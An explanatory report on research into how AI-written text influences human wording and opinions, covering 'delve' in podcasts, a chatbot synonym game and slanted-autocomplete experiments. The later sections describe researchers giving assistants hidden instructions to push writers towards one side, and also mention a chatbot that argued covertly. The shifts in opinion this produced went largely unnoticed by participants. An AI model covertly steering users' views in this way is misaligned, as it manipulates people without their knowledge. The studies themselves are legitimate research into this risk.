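# How AI-written text changes the way people speak, reason and form opinions

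## How text from a language model can influence a person, and how the influence is measured

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text, one word or part of a word at a time. A chatbot is a language model that people use in conversation, and the most familiar is OpenAI's ChatGPT. People now read text from these programs in search results and articles, ask them for advice, and write with their help. The text has recognisable patterns of wording and argument, and linguists, psychologists and political scientists have begun to test whether people pick up these patterns or the ideas that come with them.

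OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. The number of separate people is probably lower. A 2025 study by the company acknowledged that counting logins and browser cookies can count one person more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

### Where a model's habits come from

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, they train it to predict the next word across a very large body of mostly human writing. The resulting base model continues a text in the same style, whether the text is a legal brief or a forum argument. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers, collect judgements about which of two answers people prefer, and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind.

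Much of the recognisable style of AI text seems to arise during post-training. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained counterparts the same human-written openings, from news articles to college essays, and ran the continuations through AI-text detectors. One detector, Pangram, flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts. Detectors may be best at spotting the chatbot prose their makers had in mind, but the researchers also measured how much each text overlapped, word for word, with a large collection of writing from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, human text overlapped most, base-model text less, and post-trained text least.

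Post-training may lead a language model to overuse particular words because human raters slightly prefer text that contains them. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama model continue the same 9,853 biomedical abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. Juzek and Ward then asked 400 people to choose between pairs of abstracts similar in content and length, one of which contained more of the overused words. They recruited mostly from African countries because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. About half of the choices passed the checks for careless answering, and 52.4% of those favoured the abstract with more of the overused words, a preference too slight for a rater to notice. Juzek and Ward infer that training on great numbers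 of such judgements magnifies the preference, but their experiment shows only the preference itself.

Human feedback may also shape a model's habits of argument. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overuse of a classical figure in which a speaker corrects a statement for emphasis ("this is no setback, it is a beginning") and names human feedback as probably the decisive source. The evidence for this is thinner, because it extends a finding about single words to a whole construction and the paper's own measurements include no base models.

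Post-training also narrows the range of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training. They estimated that each set of 16 contained about 3.4 distinct answers for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models. Vocabulary did not narrow as the ideas did, and it became more varied on open-ended tasks. The training data affected the stage at which variety was lost. A version trained on worked solutions from just two other models lost 62% of its variety in the first step of post-training, while a version trained on more mixed examples lost 38%, but both ended at a similarly low level.

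Models from different companies may also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended question from each of 25 models, and the 50 most similar answers to a question came, on average, from about eight different models. The significance of this result is disputed, since some of the similarity comes from answering the same question. According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), 20% to 32% of answer pairs that express different ideas pass the original study's similarity threshold. Pairs from the original study pass it two to three times as often, so they show some similarity beyond this baseline, but the reanalysis leaves open whether a hivemind exists.

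Chatbots, like popular novelists and broadcasters, reach millions of people. In *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, the linguist Han (2026) notes that mass media usually carry the words of many authors, while a chatbot composes a new text for each of its many unrelated users from one set of probabilities. Users can therefore encounter the same turn of phrase without seeing the same sentence, and an update to the model can abruptly change what all of them read.

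### Four routes from a model to a person

The simplest way AI text can influence people is by being read in finished form, such as a summary above search results. Readers may or may not know where the text came from. This form of influence is convenient to study because experimenters can show everyone the same passage.

A chatbot responds to what each person says, so no two study participants receive exactly the same text, and it can produce a lot of text. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compared language learners' spoken dialogues with an AI partner and with a human one. The AI introduced 79.6 new words on average, and the human partners introduced 36.4. Learners took up 9.3% of the AI's new words and 16.2% of the humans'. After adjusting for the number of new words offered and how much the learner spoke, the difference between the partners was no longer statistically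 reliable, and the number of words offered predicted uptake better than whether the partner was an AI or a human.

In co-writing, a model suggests, continues or rewrites a person's own text. The person signs the result, but an outsider can hardly tell which words the person chose. An analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), implies that researchers used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. If words typical of language models become more common in such writing, scientists may have adopted them, or a model may have inserted them. Han notes that written data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

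Second-hand contact comes through other people, such as a colleague who drafts with a chatbot or a podcast host who has picked up its phrases. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from air pollution research, which separates the pollution in a city's air from the dose a given resident takes in. Personal exposure to AI is a person's own deliberate use, while ambient exposure reaches people through institutions, algorithms and acquaintances, whatever they themselves choose. In a US survey they report, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43% are a poor comparison group for studying the effects of contact, because they read, listen to and work with people who use it.

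### Words, framings, methods and beliefs

Contact by any of these routes can change a person's vocabulary, framing, methods of solving problems or beliefs. Lexical uptake is the adoption of words that someone has met in another person's language or a model's. Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress and in what terms, and it can shift while every stated fact stays the same. A new method might be an unfamiliar strategy in a board game, and a change in belief might be a change in confidence in a factual claim or in support for a policy. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, divides the subject similarly, into language, perspective and reasoning. Beliefs have their own category here because persuasion experiments measure them directly.

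Framing is the least familiar of these, and it can change how people act. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which Liberman and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Players cooperated significantly more often when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game", even though the rules and payoffs were identical. The name may have changed what players wanted or what they expected of each other, and a count of cooperative moves cannot distinguish between these explanations.

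In research on AI text too, a change in how a person speaks, reasons or forms opinions is not evidence that the others have changed. Someone who starts saying "delve", a word that ChatGPT overuses, may not have taken any opinion from ChatGPT. A voter whom a chatbot persuades to stop supporting a policy may defend the new view in their own words, and a player can copy a machine's winning move without understanding why it wins. Links between these changes are possible, and in some cases likely, since a person who habitually describes a tax as a burden may come to oppose it. To show such a link, a researcher has to measure both changes.

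Uptake of a word can also be confused with homogenisation, a fall in the variety of wording, style or ideas across many people's texts. A word can become more common while its alternatives stay in use. Han argues that to demonstrate such convergence, a study must show that use has become less evenly spread among the alternatives, which is a stronger finding than uptake.

### How researchers measure an effect

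To measure how a text or conversation changes a belief, researchers often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after it. The rating can also change for other reasons. People answer inconsistently, extreme answers tend to move towards the middle the second time, and the first question may itself have made people think about the issue. Researchers therefore add a control group, which does not get the text or conversation, to estimate what would have happened without it. They assign participants to the groups at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and the difference between them at the end estimates the effect.

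Suppose that on a 0–100 scale, the control group ends with an average rating of 50 and the treated group with 55. The effect is 5 points. If the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers in a group, is 25, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare this result with one from a seven-point scale or a school test. But the same 5 points would count as 0.5 SD in a like-minded group with an SD of 10. An average effect of 5 points could also mean either that everyone in the treated group shifted by 5 points, or that a tenth of them shifted by 50 and the rest didn't change.

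Researchers often call one point on such a scale a percentage point. They also use the term for changes in the share of people who hold a view. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 45% of voters, it has risen by 5 percentage points. A 5-point rise in average agreement does not mean that 5 people in 100 changed sides.

Chance differences between the groups limit what a small study can detect. With 100 people in each group of the invented example, the 95% margin of error around the 5-point effect is about 7 points either way, so the result would be compatible with no effect. With 1,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 2 points. Collecting a rating before the treatment also helps, because researchers can then subtract some of the differences that already existed between people.

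Outside a laboratory, the treatment often fails to reach some people. Suppose that the text in the example reaches only half of those assigned to it and that the others stay at 50. The average for everyone assigned is then 52.5. The intent-to-treat effect, which includes people the treatment never reached, is 2.5 points, or 0.1 SD. Researchers keep the unreached half in the analysis because people who open a message differ from people who ignore it, and dropping those who ignore it would undo the random assignment. A campaign's average effect on its whole audience is therefore 2.5 points, even though the text moves those who read it by 5. This difference matters a good deal when exposure depends on circumstance, as in an eight-week experiment whose chatbot argued covertly only when its topic came up. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a large randomised field experiment,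 reports an intent-to-treat effect of AI-generated feedback on whether researchers with little earlier use of language models later adopted them.

Researchers cannot randomly assign whole populations to live without chatbots, so they look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes people's exposure at a known time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious candidate. A researcher can track how often a word that ChatGPT favours appears in recorded speech for some years before the release, project the trend forward, and check whether later use departs from it. Words with similar meanings that ChatGPT does not favour serve as a rough control group. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in policy and model version in the same way.

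This method has trouble separating causes that occur at the same time. A new version of a model may produce a word less often just as the public starts to associate that word with AI, and either change could reduce the word's use in speech. Randomised experiments handle this problem far better, but most are short. Parikh and colleagues compare them to studying diet through a single meal in a laboratory, and add that the most rigorous experiments tested models that newer models have since surpassed.

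### Variation, transmission and selection

Research on cultural evolution, the study of how customs, techniques and language change as people copy one another, uses three terms to describe how one person's new habit spreads through a population. Variation is the existence of alternatives, such as "use" and "utilise". Transmission is the passing of a variant from one person to another through talk, writing or teaching. Selection is the process by which people copy some variants more than others, so that these become common. Machines can now take part in all three processes, an idea that *Technohybridism* (2026) credits to 2023 work by Brinkmann and colleagues on "machine culture". Generative models produce new variants, chatbots pass them on, and the algorithms that rank posts and videos affect which ones spread. Han and colleagues observe that people also select among models, by rating answers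 during training and by preferring one product to another.

In Han's account of language, a model affects which variants a speaker meets, before the speaker chooses which to repeat. The probability that a speaker in surroundings Eₛ meets a particular variant fᵢ is P(fᵢ | Eₛ). With a model M in those surroundings, the probability becomes P(fᵢ | Eₛ, M), which may be higher or lower. Frequency alone does not determine what the speaker repeats. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites experiments in which each participant learned from the one before, and rarer variants prevailed over more common ones when they suited human cognition better. People can also come to disapprove of a variant. Han expects some of the words that models use especially often to become part of ordinary speech and others never to catch on, while a few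 may spread until people recognise them as typical of AI and begin to avoid them.

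## ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

"Delve" has probably gone through all the stages Han describes, from spread to recognition to avoidance. Early versions of ChatGPT used the word so often that readers came to see it as a sign of the chatbot's writing, and its use in scientific abstracts rose sharply. But scientists who paste in a chatbot's sentences have not necessarily adopted its vocabulary. To find out whether people had adopted it, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. By 2026 they had enlarged their collection of podcasts, made their test for unscripted talk stricter and added an experiment with 496 people.

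### How strongly ChatGPT favours a word

The researchers first needed a list of ChatGPT's favourite words that did not depend on anyone's impression. They took about 18,000 scientific abstracts, had three early GPT models polish, improve or clarify them, and compared the originals with the edited versions. A word's GPT score is the difference between its log-odds in the two sets:

score = ln[p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)]

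Here p is the share of texts that contain the word at least once. If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions, its odds rise elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9, and its score is ln 11, or about 2.4. A score of zero means that editing leaves the word as common as before. Nobody knows which models and instructions people used most, so the researchers calculated each score under 1,000 random mixtures of them and took the median.

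"Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means that editing multiplied its odds by more than 50. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" all scored above 2.5. Later models used "delve" less often. In abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of the word by about 380 and GPT-4o by about 40. GPT-5, released in 2025, multiplied them by 0.7, so it used the word less than the human authors had.

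### "Delve" in unscripted podcasts

Yakura and colleagues gathered 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They used software to remove monologues, keeping only episodes in which at least two speakers took several turns. The remaining episodes could still include scripted interviews, so three assistants who did not know the study's purpose listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, based on fillers, hesitations and self-corrections. A classifier trained on their ratings was about 90% accurate on episodes held back for testing. Filtering with this classifier left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

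The team transcribed every episode with the same program, because a change of software can look like a change in speech. YouTube's own transcripts, for instance, contain a sudden rise in "um" from May 2020. The team then used a language model to check the meaning of the target words in context, so mentions of Taylor Swift did not count as uses of the adjective "swift".

To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers used a method called synthetic control. They combined data on several other words that ChatGPT had not affected to stand in for the missing control group.

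For each month, the researchers calculated the share of science and technology episodes that contained "delve". They then looked for "donor" words whose use could predict that share. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since a speaker who takes up "delve" may say "explore" less often, and words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses. They kept the 100 remaining words whose use had been most similar to that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release.

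A computer then searched for the weighted average of these words that best matched the earlier use of "delve". The result was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with six other words making up the rest. These words have little to do with "delve" in meaning, but the method assumes only that words with the same history of use would have kept rising and falling together. Their weighted average after November 2022 therefore estimates how often "delve" would have been used without ChatGPT.

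Between 13 and 18 months after the release, about 44% more episodes contained "delve" than the blend predicted. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeated the procedure with each of the 100 donor words in place of "delve". None departed from its own prediction as sharply, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

The table gives the gap between actual and predicted use of "delve" in each group of podcasts, with 95% confidence intervals.

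| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise is clear only in science and technology, where speakers had probably seen the most AI text. By the end of the period, the estimate for every group had fallen below the prediction, but only the interval for the general sample excludes zero. "Delve" therefore lost its gains in science and technology podcasts, but it is unclear whether it became rarer there than it would have been without ChatGPT. The sports result is puzzling because the estimated fall is as large as any other group's, although no rise came before it.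 The interval for sports is very wide, and the blends may also predict less well more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", also favourites of ChatGPT, stayed above their predicted levels after "delve" had dropped back. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their synthetic controls after the release, 13 of them clearly, while two clearly fell. The average gain was modest, at about 7% a year, or 11% over the 18 months that the researchers analysed. They also report that the typical word peaked about 50% above its control, but the yearly gain is a better guide to the usual change because a peak reflects only a word's highest point.

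The timing supports a link with ChatGPT. When the researchers tested 28 earlier months as false release dates, the trend in the use of the same 36 words showed no comparable change. Words that ChatGPT uses relatively rarely did not become less common in speech, so speakers seem to have added some words without dropping others.

ChatGPT's release also changed what people discuss on technology podcasts, which could account for part of the rise. "GPU" and "Python" became more common too, and ChatGPT favours neither word. A change of subject therefore cannot easily explain why the gains cluster among the words with the highest scores, though it may have helped individual words such as "innovative". The podcast data also don't record what speakers had read or used, so a host could have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, a scientific paper or an earlier guest.

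### Synonyms in a guessing game

The experiment addresses this gap by controlling what people hear from a chatbot. Participants saw six pictures, questioned a chatbot based on GPT-4o to work out which one it was describing, and then described that picture aloud. The researchers had prepared 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug" or "to fix" and "to repair". Over 12 rounds, the chatbot stuck to one word from each of nine pairs, even if the participant used the other. The researchers randomly assigned which set of synonyms it used for each participant.

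During the game, participants used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Finally, they saw both words beside a picture and were asked which they preferred. They chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

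Yakura and colleagues interpret this as entrenchment, in which repeated exposure strengthens a word in memory until it comes to mind more readily. Three minutes is a short time to test that. The participants were also still describing pictures for a future player of the same game, so they may have kept to words that had already worked. People do adjust their wording to what they think a partner is capable of. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, cite an experiment in which people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites evidence that people align more with a partner they believe to be a computer. Adjusting to a partner explains the forced-choice result less well, since nobody had to understand the answer.

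Either way, the random assignment shows that a chatbot's wording can change a person's wording, at least for a few minutes. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it cannot show that chatbots have more influence than people. Yakura and colleagues estimate that the effect is about as large as in studies of human dialogue.

### Smaller studies of speech and chat

A second podcast study found a similar overall pattern but different results for some words. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, taking the same number of episodes from each show before and after 2022. They looked for 34 words associated with AI and found 20. As a group, these 20 became significantly more common, while the frequency of a set of their synonyms barely changed. The use of "surpass" and "boast"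 more than doubled.

The rate of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% in the larger study, but the rise was not statistically significant because the word was used only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times after. "Crucial" fell by a quarter and "groundbreaking" by 41%, though the fall in "groundbreaking" was not significant. Both words rose in the data of Yakura and colleagues. The evidence is therefore stronger for ChatGPT's favourite words as a group than for any one of them.

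Anderson and colleagues add that use of "align" may have risen because people were discussing the alignment of AI with human values. Episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast also supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, so he and his guests affect the later figures more. The study does not estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, and several of the words were already becoming more common before 2022. Anderson and colleagues suggest that language models may have amplified an existing trend.

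Conference talks let researchers compare how the same people speak and write. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. Eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant" and "crucial", became more common in both, though the trend was weaker in the talks. One possible explanation is that a model often wrote part of the abstract, while the speaker had only picked up some of its vocabulary. But researchers may also draft their talks and slides with a chatbot, and words read from a slide are poor evidence of how someone speaks spontaneously.

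*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) found much less imitation than the guessing game did. In the experiment, 312 people found an embassy on a map with help from either a warm, encouraging chatbot or a terse one. The warm chatbot wrote more and used more positive words, but its users did not write longer messages and showed no clear sign of adopting its positive vocabulary or general style. Some narrower features did match, such as how often people and their chatbot used numbers, but that may be because both were discussing the same route.

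The difference between the two tasks may explain the different results. In the guessing game, people met each word several times and then had to name the same things the chatbot had named. Someone looking for an embassy has little reason to repeat a chatbot's encouragement. Whether people adopt a word may depend on whether they need it soon after meeting it, which would make "boast" or "showcase" easier to pick up than a whole manner of speaking.

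### Why web text cannot show uptake

AI-associated language has increased much more visibly on the web. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* (August 2026) analyses 490,000 English-language web pages. Use of 27 words and phrases, including "delve", "tapestry" and "showcase", rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 26.0 at the start of 2026. Em dashes roughly doubled, from 5.8 to 11.2. All the pages were published after ChatGPT's release, so the data can't be used to compare these increases with an earlier trend.

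Even with such a trend, the figures could not show that people had changed how they write. Suppose that human authors use the 27 expressions 12 times per 10,000 words and models use them 40 times. If models wrote half of the web's new text, the average would be 26, close to Pew's latest figure, even though no human author had changed. The average could be the same if models wrote a smaller share and people used the expressions somewhat more than before. Many pages also mix human and AI writing, because one drafted the text and the other revised it.

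"Underscore" shows why trends in writing may not carry over to speech. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), it was the most frequent of the AI-associated terms studied in the full texts of biomedical papers after ChatGPT's release. In the podcasts studied by Yakura and colleagues, its use fell relative to its synthetic control. Anderson and colleagues found no instances of the verb in 22 million words of speech. Academic authors may keep "underscore" when a model suggests it because it suits academic writing.

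### Words that people avoid, and newer habits

Scientists seem to have begun avoiding "delve" almost as soon as researchers identified it as a sign of ChatGPT use. Several papers listed such words in March and April 2024. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked them in the abstracts of 1.3 million arXiv papers and found that "delve", "intricate" and others peaked in the first quarter of 2024 and declined from April. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses often but which seldom arouses suspicion, kept rising.

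The fall could also reflect a change in the models. Geng and Trotta think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024, after the decline had begun. Authors may have kept using chatbots but deleted the telltale words or told the model to leave them out. When Geng and Trotta told a model to avoid the words, they became rarer but did not disappear.

In speech, the two causes coincided. The use of "delve" in podcasts began to fall around mid-2024, when GPT-4o became free to use and the word's reputation was spreading. If people had only encountered "delve" less often, its use might have returned to its old level. A fall well below that level would suggest that speakers were avoiding the word, and the general sample of podcasts offers some evidence of this. But GPT-5 uses "delve" less than human authors do, so reduced exposure might eventually also push its use below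 the old level. None of these studies asked speakers why they had stopped using the word.

Readers now complain more about constructions than about single words. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted "rather than" in papers on natural language processing, the field that develops language software. The phrase was seven times as common in 2026 as in 2019, while the similar phrase "instead of" became less common. The researchers also had GPT-6-sol write papers from real titles and abstracts, and these contained "rather than" about twice as often as the real papers of 2026.

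Two of the researchers also judged 1,000 of these contrasts without knowing their source. They found almost none from 2019 annoying, but about one in ten from 2026. They seldom agreed on which ones were annoying, so there may be no simple rule for telling a tiresome contrast from a useful one.

"It's not X, it's Y" is better known as a mark of AI writing, but it was too rare in these papers for the researchers to measure. Pew found that such contrasts, usually called negative parallelism, rose from 0.9 to 2.4 per 10,000 words of web text between the start of 2023 and the start of 2026. It is unknown whether people also say them more often. The evidence on "load-bearing", a builder's term that chatbots are said to apply to any essential assumption or sentence, is still anecdotal. Readers report noticing it everywhere, but people notice a phrase more once someone has pointed it out.

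### When later models train on AI-shaped text

Developers train new models on text from the web, which now contains a good deal of AI writing, as well as writing and transcribed speech from people who may have picked up words from AI. Anderson and colleagues describe a loop in which what people write today becomes training data and shapes the output of later models, which people then read.

*Technohybridism* separates two processes within this loop. People can adopt, edit and pass on a model's phrases even if no developer trains on them. The second process is retraining, and its best-known danger is model collapse. The paper summarises work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained indiscriminately on the output of earlier models stop producing the rarer kinds of text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original human data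 and adding synthetic text to it.

That remedy requires a supply of human language that models have not influenced, and Yakura and colleagues argue that even unscripted speech no longer provides one. Their data support a limited version of this claim. A few dozen words became moderately more common, but most of spoken English stayed the same, and a transcript from 2024 is still very different from a chatbot's output.

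The history of "delve" also suggests that the loop doesn't always amplify a habit that has spread through the available text. The word became far more common in scientific writing in 2023 and early 2024, but GPT-5 uses it less than human authors do. Yakura and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's reaction to the word's notoriety. Developers are more likely to correct a habit that users mock than one nobody has noticed.

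### From words to thought

Based on their word counts, Yakura and colleagues describe the uptake of ChatGPT's vocabulary as cultural transmission from machines to humans, and warn that a few companies could acquire "latent cultural influence at scale". They also ask which "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" might spread the same way. Anderson and colleagues raise a similar concern about a "seep-in" effect, in which people absorb a model's preferences through repeated exposure. They argue that this seems harmless for single words but more serious if political or social beliefs can seep in too.

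If culture includes the words people habitually use, the podcast study is good evidence of cultural transmission, but it didn't measure how people think. The experiment is even less able to detect a change in thinking, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs of words that describe the same thing, and a person can switch from "cup" to "mug" without changing any belief about the object.

The argument for a wider influence is an analogy. People took up the chatbot's words without noticing, so they might take up its associations or assumptions in the same way. The analogy is somewhat convincing where the choice of words also frames the issue. But a speaker can start saying "mug" without giving anything up, whereas accepting a claim can mean abandoning another belief or disagreeing with friends. People may therefore resist new opinions more than new words.

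Researchers could test directly whether adopting a chatbot's words changes people's opinions. In a variant of the guessing game, the chatbot could call the same group "protesters" with some participants and "rioters" with others, and participants would later judge what the police should do. If the wording changed their judgements, especially among those who had adopted the chatbot's word, that would be evidence of a link between vocabulary and opinion. It would not be conclusive, because people who already disliked the group might adopt "rioters" more readily. A stronger test would also randomly assign some participants to use the chatbot's word in their own descriptions and others to avoid it.

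## Writing with an assistant that has opinions

An autocomplete tool can suggest a whole claim, with a reason, before the writer has thought of one. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether adopting a model's language is linked to adopting its opinions, which the studies of single words could not show. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, using a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT.

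### A slanted autocomplete

The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that continued their text in grey whenever they paused, and they could accept its words with the tab key, ask for another suggestion or keep typing. For some participants, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for others that it is bad. The software had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model's suggestions otherwise tended to agree with anyone who argued strongly for the other side.

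Judges then labelled each sentence in the replies. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this, since paid participants finish sooner if they accept the assistant's suggestions. The effect was largest among people who wrote for less than 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant.

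In a survey after the task, 45% of writers with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Across the full range of answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 SD the other way. Both shifts are less than half the 0.5 SD effect on the essays, so some writers probably accepted sentences they did not believe.

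Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, because people who have stated a position may feel bound to it. As a result, they could compare the groups but not measure how each person's opinion changed. The control group saw no arguments, so a plain list of the autocomplete's arguments might have shifted opinions just as much.

### Later experiments, and warnings that failed

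Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues dealt with both problems in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had an autocomplete tool based on GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments before they wrote, and a control group had neither.

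The autocomplete group ended nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group on a five-point scale, about an eighth of its range. The list had a weaker effect. An argument therefore seems to have more influence when people see it while writing a sentence, although they may also have read the list less carefully.

For the second experiment, the researchers collected the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some of them with a GPT-4 assistant that leaned left or right depending on the topic. Those who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, and the control group did not.

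In the first experiment, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text, which suggests that reading suggestions can be enough to change opinions. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers randomly assigned who had an assistant, but participants chose whether to use its text. Those who accepted none of it may have differed from the control group from the start.

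Few people noticed the slant. About three-quarters of those who wrote with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of the writers who agreed with their assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

The researchers expected people to resist the influence if they knew about the bias. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task and told others right after it. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues wonder whether a warning has to appear beside the suggestion, as people write, to work. The result may not apply to warnings in a conversation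 with a chatbot, where people can more easily see that the chatbot is arguing with them.

Naaman has also pointed out that a shift among 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could change the outcome of an American election. The experiments give little basis for estimating that risk, because the assistants were designed to be strongly biased, participants rated policies rather than voting, and the researchers measured only short-term effects.

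### From the screen to the rating

In one example reported by Science News, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence by arguing that the death penalty "violates the Eighth Amendment", the part of the US constitution that bans cruel and unusual punishment. Participants later rated their position on the question from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure".

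Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied what happens between the suggestion and the rating. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played back each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, which add detail about how that experiment's effect arose but don't independently confirm it.

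According to their account, a suggestion first takes the writer's attention. Someone who pauses after "In my view" might be about to think of deterrence, or of the risk of executing an innocent person. About two seconds later, a finished sentence about the constitution appears at the cursor. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one interviewee said of such moments. "I'm reading the sentence." This reading takes time. In the logs, people with an assistant took 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one.

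The writer now has to decide whether to keep the sentence, which is easier than deciding what to say. Interviewees usually kept a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some kept anything that did not contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". In the same way, a person with mild doubts about executions could accept the point about the Eighth Amendment without ever having thought of the death penalty as a constitutional question, and the essay would then frame the issue as the suggestion did.

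Next, the writer adapts the text. One interviewee deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, then explained from personal experience how social media connects people. The result was more cautious and personal than the suggestion, but its main claim still came from the assistant. The writer of the death penalty essay might soften "violates" to "seems to violate" and add a case from the news. Interviewees felt in control throughout because they could always delete what they had accepted.

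By the time they give a rating, a writer who might otherwise have chosen 3 has written a reasoned case for "yes". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this might raise the rating for several reasons. People may want their rating to match their essay, or they may infer what they believe from what they have written. The arguments for one side may also be easier to recall. The researchers did not design the experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

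Even a suggestion that the writer rejects can affect the essay. Some interviewees wrote rebuttals to the assistant, and so spent time on its topics. In the logs, the odds that an essay covered a topic were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people typed themselves. People with either assistant also wrote about a narrower range of topics than people without one. But rebuttals explain a change of topic better than a change of opinion, since arguing against a claim should not normally make someone believe it.

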